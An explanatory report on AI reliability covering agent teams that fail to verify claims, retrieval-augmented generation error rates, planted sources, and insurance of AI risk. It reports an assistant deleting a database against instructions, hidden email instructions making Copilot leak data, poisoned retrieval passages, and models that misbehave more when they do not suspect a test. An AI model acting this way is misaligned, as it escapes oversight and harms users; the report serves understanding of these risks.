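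On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several sources, giving agents access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Encrypting the agents' messages would not have corrected their wrong answers. The agents used fairly small, freely downloadable models, so stronger models might fail less often.

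Newer models have a related weakness. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents using recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, represented different people or organisations. It found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, the lead agent accepted website text quoted by another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

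This makes a false message dangerous even if nobody has altered it. In some of the runs, the researchers privately told one agent to conceal a fact about a security incident. A signature on that agent's report would still have been valid. The signature could help a court decide who should pay, because it would show which organisation's agent had made the false claim.

### Which danger is greater

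The discussions studied by Pitre and colleagues had no outside attacker, so they can't show how often interference causes harm. The experiments by He and colleagues all included an attacker, so they show what interference can do but not how common it is. The 94.9% from one study therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the 70% from the other.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 purchases a year. They make a mistake in 3% of them, at an average cost of $200 per mistake, so mistakes cost $60,000 a year. Attackers interfere less often, but 70% of their attempts succeed, and each success costs the company $20,000.

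| Purchases that an attacker interferes with | Cost of interference | Cost of agents' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $14,000 | $60,000 |

The company should begin by signing its messages in the first case and by checking its agents' work in the second. Nobody has good figures for how often interference happens, so the company can't tell which case it is in. Signing may take little enough effort to be worth doing in both cases, but a company that signs its messages and then stops checking orders could end up worse off.

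Known incidents give a rough idea of the range of causes. Help Net Security describes three of the five in the table.

| Incident | What happened | Would signed messages have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | A coding assistant deleted a company database after instructions to change nothing | No, there was no attacker |
| EchoLeak | Hidden instructions in an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data | No, the email arrived exactly as the attacker wrote it |
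| postmark-mcp | After 15 harmless versions, a tool for agents began sending data to outsiders | No, the tool was the intended recipient |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attackers published versions of a gateway program that stole passwords | No, the malicious code ran on users' own computers |
| Malicious routers, 2026 | Routers altered replies and used planted passwords | Partly, because signatures reveal changes but don't hide passwords |

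Only the last of these involved an intermediary changing messages on their way to an agent. But five well-known cases aren't a fair sample, and interference with messages may be harder to notice than a missing database.

The public record of the router case is also misleading. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes "real cryptocurrency theft". The cryptocurrency was real, but it belonged to the researchers, who had left its key as bait. In a count of victims, this case is therefore not equivalent to an attack on an ordinary company.

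Better incident records could help investigators distinguish interference from other causes. The sending and receiving computers could each keep a hash of every message, stored where neither the agents nor the gateway could change it. With 32-byte hashes, a million messages would need only 32 megabytes at each end. A difference between the two hashes after an incident would show that the message had been changed on the way. If the hashes matched, investigators would examine the sending agent for a hijacking or an ordinary mistake. They would also have to trace how the attacker got in, because the gateway could have read the message and stolen a password from it without changing it.

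Companies would need to report how many messages their agents sent as well as how many incidents they had, since 20 cases of interference among 10,000 messages is a much higher rate than 20 among 10 billion. Researchers could add to these reports by sending test messages and planted passwords through a random sample of the gateways that businesses actually use. Liu and colleagues have shown that this method works on cheap routers.

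## Does giving a model documents to answer from make its answers true?

Encrypting a message can keep it unchanged in delivery without making it true. The usual measure against a model's false statements is retrieval (also called retrieval grounding or retrieval-augmented generation, RAG), which gives the model documents to answer from. Retrieval roughly halved the failure rate of the agent teams that Pitre and colleagues studied.

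Retrieval prevents many errors when the documents contain the answer. When they don't, models often answer anyway. If a document contains a false claim, the model can repeat it.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose an employee asks his company's AI assistant how many weeks of paid leave new fathers get. Software has already split the staff handbook into passages of a few hundred words and indexed them. In a common design, a model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the employee's question in the same way and picks out the five or so closest passages. It gives these to a language model, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model writes an answer and links to the passage it used.

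Every stage of this process can go wrong.

| Stage | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing relevant turns up | The handbook doesn't mention fathers |
| Search | The passage is relevant but insufficient | It says that leave increases after two years, but not by how much |
| Documents | The source is false, outdated or planted | The index still includes the 2019 handbook |
| Writing | The answer departs from its source | The passage gives two weeks and the model writes four |
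| Citation | The link doesn't support the claim | It leads to the policy on sick pay |

Air Canada's chatbot had the last of these problems when it linked to a page with the opposite policy.

*Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches repairs to types of error. For example, limiting a search to the past two weeks helps with outdated sources, but not with a model that misreads current ones. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which the model decides when to search, reads the results and searches again if it needs more. This suits questions that depend on several facts, though an early mistake can misdirect later searches.

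Retrieval mainly brings a model's answers into line with the documents it is given, so the answers are true only if the documents are. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate hallucinations that conflict with known facts from those that depart from the text given to the model. For example, if an assistant answers from a 2019 handbook that gives fathers two weeks of leave, and the company now gives four, its answer of "two" matches the handbook but is wrong.

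### Where most of the errors come from

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions. The search finds sufficient passages for 800 of them, and the model gets 5% of those 800 wrong. It gets 60% of the other 200 wrong.

| Passages | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 800 | 40 |
| Insufficient | 200 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 |

The overall error rate across the 1,000 questions is 16%, and three-quarters of the errors come from the 200 questions with insufficient passages. A better model that halved the 5% error rate on the other 800 would prevent 20 errors. Better search that found sufficient passages for 900 questions would prevent 55.

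Like the hospital's assistant in the earlier example, this one could decline to answer when its passages are insufficient, which would prevent 120 wrong answers but lose 80 right ones. To do this, it would need a way to recognise insufficient passages. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used a language model whose judgements agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The last row of the table assumes that such a check misjudges 7% of questions with sufficient passages and 7% of those without.

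| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 840 | 160 | 0 |
| Decline with a perfect check | 760 | 40 | 200 |
| Decline with a 93% accurate check | 712 | 46 | 242 |

The imperfect check still prevents most of the errors. But it also declines to answer 56 questions whose passages were good, and employees who keep getting "I don't know" may go back to asking a colleague.

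Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, use a simple rule. If a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as a right answer is worth, and declining is worth nothing, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least

k ÷ (k + 1)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. It is right only 40% of the time when its passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, so it should decline those questions if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

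### Tests with a fixed set of documents

Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020. They asked people to compare pairs of quiz clues, one written by a model with retrieval and one by a similar model without it. People judged the retrieval model's clue more factual in 43% of pairs and less factual in 7%. Later researchers studied why models with retrieval still made errors.

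Joren and colleagues separated failures of search from failures of the model. They call retrieved passages sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about his train to Marseille would make it sufficient. Sufficient passages can still be false. A planted page with a clear false answer counts as sufficient, so an assistant that declines only when its passages are insufficient will still repeat the falsehood.

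On three sets of questions, leading models of 2024 sometimes gave wrong answers even when the passages they were given contained enough information to answer correctly. When the passages didn't, the models were still right 35% to 62% of the time, partly because some questions had only two possible answers and partly because the models filled gaps from their training. When they weren't right, they tended to give a wrong answer rather than decline, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more than the others.

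Retrieval also made the models decline fewer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. A model should decline less often when the documents contain the answer, but these models also declined less often when the documents didn't contain it.

Joren and colleagues then combined the check for sufficient passages with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and let the model answer only if the combined score was high enough. This raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2% to 10%. On one set of questions, Gemini's accuracy rose by more than 5% compared with using confidence alone, but only when it left about 30% of the questions unanswered.

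In a newer test from August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues compared three retrieval products, one of which is sold by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. They collected one document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, loaded all the documents into each product and asked every question three times. Eighteen documents turned out not to contain the answer, so the researchers could also see what each product did when the answer was missing.

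| System | Right | Declined | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with retrieval | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini, with retrieval | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai, with retrieval | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI, without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | Not applicable |

Retrieval cut wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%, but the test favoured retrieval. The questions came from a collection designed to be hard for models working from memory. The documents also contained the answer 98% of the time, and few companies have records that complete.

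Gemini gave an answer in 53 of the 54 trials where the documents lacked one, and 33 of those answers were right. The right answers would help someone who only wants to know a fact. A law firm asking about its own contracts would have more reason to worry, because a model can't have learned their contents in training and would have to make something up. Although do Rosario and colleagues did not test any private documents, they expect this to happen with them.

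Their conflict of interest doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. CustomGPT.ai's product came last of the three on their main score, and they released their records for others to check. Their product was also the only one without an instruction to decline to answer. Still, they emphasise declining, which their product does well, and its small lead over OpenAI's product is not meaningful with only 18 questions.

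The CustomGPT.ai product gave citations with 98% of its wrong answers to questions that its documents covered. A citation is therefore a poor sign that an answer is right.

### Repairing answers that depart from their source

A model can also add details that its source doesn't contain. In one widely used test set of 2,700 answers and summaries by older models, human reviewers found unsupported content in 943, or 35%. For example, one source reported that a woman could go to prison for 15 years, and the model added that police had arrested her on March 26.

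Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to repair such answers automatically. Their software flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers as faulty, split them into separate claims and checked each claim against the source. It then repaired the unsupported claims by deleting them, replacing them with text from the source or rewriting them. Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80% but left more errors. In the prison example, deletion removed the whole sentence, and rewriting removed only the invented date.

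The checking was the weak point. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could match to the human reviews, but 60% of the claims it flagged were fine. It also led to edits in most of the answers that contained no errors. Ratings from three language models all put the same repair first, but differed on how well the repairs worked. Deletion cut the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to one model's ratings, but by only 4 according to another's.

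### Audits of tools in use

In 2023, companies that sell legal research tools advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations, and one promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools did better than GPT-4, a general model, so retrieval helped, but the advertising was false. The companies have since updated the tools, so these figures apply to the 2024 versions.

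For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with their sources, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Many of the answers counted in the 45% may have been accurate but badly sourced, although the figure is often quoted as an error rate.

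More recent results for news are better. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages over two weeks in February 2026, and put them to six models with web search, usually within a day of publication. The best four models answered more than 90% correctly, while an older, smaller model did worst at 69%. In a test with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing would score 20%. This is strong evidence that retrieval helps with recent events, which a model can't have learned in training.

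When the chatbots didn't have the options to choose from, their accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 points on average. They would probably do worse on news from smaller outlets, because the BBC is prominent online and easy to search.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, breaks down the 1,497 wrong answers. In 38.8% the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it answered from a similar source with different facts. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Search was therefore the main problem, as in the invented staff handbook example.

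Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79%, than in the other languages, at 89% to 91%. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English sources. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language website, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. The answer counted as wrong because it didn't match the article, though the website's figure may have been correct.

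Small errors in the question reduced accuracy much more. When Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each question, such as who had said something, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Noticing the error didn't always lead to a correct answer. According to Stanford HAI, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

The most widely read answers of this kind are Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which reach more than two billion people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in the spring of 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could collect. Overviews averaged about 13 claims, so a typical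 one had at least one unsupported claim.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Xu and colleagues also found little relation between a website's credibility and how well its pages supported the claims. Google can't solve the problem just by citing better websites, because a model can misreport a good source as easily as a bad one.

An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, cites an earlier audit in which the vast majority of overviews on pregnancy and baby care omitted basic medical safeguards. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal these omissions.

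Citations are meant to let readers catch such errors, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Planted sources

Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood can plant it in the documents the chatbot searches. The planted text has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it and state the false answer clearly. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to a database of millions, and the models gave the planted answer about 90% of the time.

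NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from the internet. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Many chatbots gained web search during that year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web search made them more useful and accurate for some questions, but also led them to spread more falsehoods.

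Part of the rise came instead from chatbots no longer declining questions. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which quotes NewsGuard, the share they declined fell from 31% to zero over the same period. In 2024 they repeated the false claim in response to 18% of all questions, but they answered only 69% of them, so 26% of their answers repeated it. As a share of answers, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, which is worrying but much less than double. The share of questions in which they corrected the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

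The rate was back to just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each of these audits uses only ten false claims, so the choice of claims can easily change the result.

In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots with 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare, which is true, but people who have just seen a false story are the most likely to ask about it.

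One of the failures came from a planted source. A network of pro-Russian websites spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and alleged that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Publishing a correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it wrote about those claims.

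### Why the laboratory results look so much better

The error rates in these studies range from 2% to 45%, mostly because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Where the answers came from | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Rosario and colleagues | Documents collected for the questions | A wrong answer | 2–3% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | The web | A wrong choice among five options | 4–31% |
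| Xu and colleagues | The web | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% of claims |
| Magesh and Surani | Legal databases | A wrong answer or an unsupportive citation | 17–33% |
| NPR | The web | Anything short of a full correction | About 25% |
| EBU | The web | Any significant problem | 45% |

In laboratory tests, researchers usually choose documents that contain the answer, while a web search may return an old page, a joke or propaganda. Researchers' questions are also clearer than those of real users, who misremember names and ask about things that never happened. Suzgun and colleagues showed that such mistakes can badly affect a model's answers.

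Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 13 claims has a 49% chance of containing at least one error. A laboratory test of one-claim answers and a field audit of 13-claim answers could therefore produce error rates of 5% and 49% for the same system.

A company choosing a product should therefore give little weight to a published error rate unless it was measured on documents, questions and answer lengths similar to the company's own.

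### When someone wants the answer to be false

Retrieval is meant to reduce mistakes. It doesn't stop a propagandist who asks a model for 50 articles blaming Ukraine for damage that Russian shells did to a monastery. It may even help him by supplying real names and dates that make the story more convincing. Stopping him requires other measures, such as having models refuse the request or having social networks remove his fake accounts.

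NewsGuard's regular audits mix the two problems because they include requests to write something that spreads the false claim, as well as neutral and leading questions. A chatbot may comply with such a request even if it would call the claim false when asked directly, and better documents wouldn't change that. The test with NPR used only neutral and leading questions, so it better measures what happens to people who want the truth.

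The two problems also make each other worse. NPR reports that at least one pro-Russian site now publishes more articles because propagandists use AI to write them, which gives chatbots more of its pages to find. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Blocking known propaganda sites from the search would help with these outlets, but not with a new site that copies the look of a real magazine.

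### A test that would settle the question

A company that runs a chatbot could take a random sample of its users' questions and answer half with retrieval and half without. Reviewers who didn't know which answers used retrieval would record whether each one was true, whether its sources supported it and whether the chatbot had declined to answer. For wrong answers, a second group would check the retrieved passages to see whether the search or the model had failed.

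If wrong answers fell from 4% to 3%, the company would need about 5,300 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per answer, checking them all would take nearly 1,800 hours. Few universities could easily pay for this, but Google or OpenAI could.

Private documents need a different test, because outsiders can't see them and the companies that own them rarely publish their test results. Researchers could write a staff handbook for a fictional company, so that no model could have learned its contents in training. They could leave out the answers to some questions, plant false answers to others, and count how often each product declined to answer, repeated the falsehood or invented an answer. The same handbook would work for every product, as long as nobody put it online, where future models might learn it.

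## Can the remaining risk be estimated well enough to insure or accept it?

A company that adds retrieval to its chatbot will still get some wrong answers. Insuring against them or sensibly accepting them requires an estimate of the residual risk, because an insurer has to set a premium and the company has to know whether the risk is within its limit.

The remaining risk can now be estimated fairly well for driverless cars, but only poorly for most other AI systems. Estimates are worst for failures that would strike thousands of companies at once and for disasters that have never happened.

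### What an insurer needs

| Condition | Why it matters | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Past losses help predict future ones | A hiring tool and a medical chatbot fail in different ways |
| Independent losses | Good and bad luck roughly cancel out | Thousands of companies rely on the same few models |
| A measurable record | The insurer can calculate a price | Most uses are new, and the models keep changing |
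| Limited moral hazard | Customers stay careful | Insurers can't easily see how a customer uses AI |

These conditions condense a list of nine that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applies all nine to generative AI (AI that creates text, images or other content). Jia, Eling and Wang judged that generative AI violates three of them under traditional insurance, because the largest possible losses are too big, the average loss is too high, and insurers know too little about their customers' systems. They call these ratings subjective and open to debate.

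Their survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses found that companies wanted insurance more if they used generative AI heavily or had already suffered severe failures with it. If the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy, which economists call adverse selection, a price based on the average company's risk will be too low.

CSIS cites cases that show how widely losses vary. Air Canada paid C$812 over a wrong answer from its chatbot, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. The average of the three, about $500 million, would be a poor estimate of any of them. But these cases have almost nothing in common except AI. An insurer that covered only wrong answers from airline chatbots would probably see much steadier losses, so part of the difficulty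 of estimating losses comes from treating "AI risk" as one thing.

### When one failure hits every customer

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance every year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year, give or take 3, for an average annual loss of $10 million. If all the clients rely on one model that fails for everyone at once, the average loss is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion.

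If the failures were independent, an insurer with $25 million available would run out of money less than once in 10,000 years. With the shared model, it would run out the first time the model failed, and its clients would get 2.5 cents on the dollar.

Spreading the clients evenly across several models helps, as long as the models fail independently.

| Number of models | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Loss from each failure |
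|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1 billion |
| 5 | 4.9% | $200 million |
| 50 | 39% | $20 million |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | $1 million |

The expected loss is $10 million a year in every row. But businesses don't have 50 leading models to choose from, and models from different companies may share a weakness, just as layers of protection can.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the only new insurability problem among these threats is dependence on a few models. Their evidence came mostly from public product descriptions, so it shows what insurers advertise, which may differ from what insurers would pay. Dependence on one system can create the same problem within a single company. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision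 system that passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

Limiting each policy to $25 million doesn't solve the problem, because 1,000 clients could still claim a total of $25 billion after one failure. The insurer could also limit its total payment for any one model's failure to, say, $100 million. That would protect the insurer, but if all 1,000 clients claimed equally, each would get only $100,000.

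### The new exclusions

Many American insurers can now exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording, published its exclusions in July 2025, and insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later. According to CSIS, regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a review that found 4,078 state-level filing records by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. Trades Coverage, which carried out the review, sells insurance and so has a reason to draw attention to gaps in cover. The figures don't measure how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer that files an exclusion in 40 states can create 40 records and may never add it to anyone's policy. CSIS notes that AIG,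 one of the insurers that filed, has no current plans to use its exclusion.

The three main forms all apply to commercial general liability insurance, which many businesses buy to cover harms they cause to others, such as injury, property damage or defamation.

| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot gives a customer instructions that start a fire |
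| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advert defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work | A deck designed with AI collapses after the builder has left |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI broadly, to include any learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses".

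Most of the argument is about the words "arising out of". Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, a law firm's guide to the forms, warns that even incidental use of AI may trigger an exclusion. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how much timber a deck needs, and the deck later collapses because a worker fitted the wrong bolts. On the broadest reading, the insurer might refuse to pay because AI played some part in the project.

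The builder has a good argument that the wrong bolts would have failed no matter who estimated the timber. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains that courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, and that a policy may still apply if the injury could have happened without AI. The builder's case would be much weaker if the chatbot had also chosen the bolts. As of July 2026, there was no leading court case on how to read these exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

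Another insurer, W. R. Berkley, has written a wider exclusion for other types of policy, including those that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover just because someone suing it mentioned AI, which seems excessive.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions an insurer might refuse a client. A builder would probably prefer a policy that excludes AI to no policy, but the builder has to know about the exclusion. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms that Jia and colleagues surveyed in 2025 believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Many may have been right at the time, but if an insurer has since added an exclusion that a firm hasn't noticed, the firm now bears the risk without having decided to accept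 it.

### New policies and their limits

Some insurers are selling cover for AI instead of excluding it. Munich Re agrees with its customer on a target for a model's accuracy or error rate, and pays if the model does worse. This suits tasks whose errors can be counted, such as reading invoices. Armilla, a specialist that works with insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers hallucinations and other failures up to $25 million per client, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, which leaves out most small businesses.

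These limits are far too low for the largest AI developers. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) describes the settlement as the largest in history, and CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds.

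Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that its customer owns and funds. A captive requires the developer to set money aside, but the developer still bears any loss that the captive doesn't pass on to a reinsurer. A captive is therefore mostly a way of accepting risk, even though it is formally a transfer.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that several kinds of policy already cover AI liability, and that cyber insurance, which also began with a few small products, is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's finding that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in policies that don't mention it, but adds that some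 critics in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary losses, though cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. Cyber insurers have also survived a failure that hit many policyholders at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the analysts CyberCube estimated insured losses at no more than about $1.5 billion. But most of those computers were working again within days, and an AI model that gave thousands of companies subtly wrong advice for six months could cause far larger losses.

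*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, argues that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and monitoring. But AIUC thinks AI agents are becoming harder to insure for now, because their abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability.

### A risk with a good record

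Waymo has much better data than most AI companies. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If the human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes, Waymo's cars would have had 180. Chance would usually change that number by only about 13 in either direction, so it can't explain the difference.

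The analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers the company used for comparison, but insurance claims support the result. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

Even this record provides little evidence about deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than the average American driver. Years of safe driving on city streets also didn't show how the cars would handle construction zones on freeways.

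Most AI systems have nothing comparable. People notice car crashes and can count the miles between them, but nobody knows how many of a chatbot's answers have misled someone. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that merely use AI barely appear in it, even though they are the companies insurers would most often cover.

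Lawsuit counts have a similar weakness. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that US lawsuits involving generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. Use of generative AI also grew enormously in those years, so the risk of a lawsuit per use may have risen or fallen.

Shared failures are even harder to measure. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3 ÷ *n*. When 1,000 companies use the same model for a year, they provide 1,000 company-years of evidence about their separate mistakes but only one model-year of evidence about a failure of the model itself. Showing that the yearly chance of such a failure is below 1% would take about 300 model-years without one. With ten major models, that means 30 years, and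 developers replace their models much more often than that.

### Numbers for disasters that haven't happened

Researchers have tried asking experts to estimate the risk because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

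A forecasting tournament in 2022 revealed a larger disagreement. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting other events) gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other but hardly changed their minds.

Other researchers break a disaster into steps. In 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. This makes it easier to see where two experts disagree, but the uncertainties multiply. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of about nine, even if the errors are independent and partly cancel out.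 If the estimated loss were $100 million a year, the actual loss could then be anywhere from about $11 million to $900 million.

The record of AI forecasts is also discouraging. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected more progress than most people, yet he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

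The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. This is a reason to distrust very low estimates of catastrophe that depend on AI improving slowly. The higher estimates could still be wrong, because someone can predict test scores well but misjudge how much harm a capable model will do.

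### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model directly, instead of asking forecasters, runs into the same problem of test awareness as Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of that model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects it is being tested and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects this in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in about 0.3% of them. If it suspects this in only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave in about 4.5% of that work, 15 times as often as in the tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for this difference.

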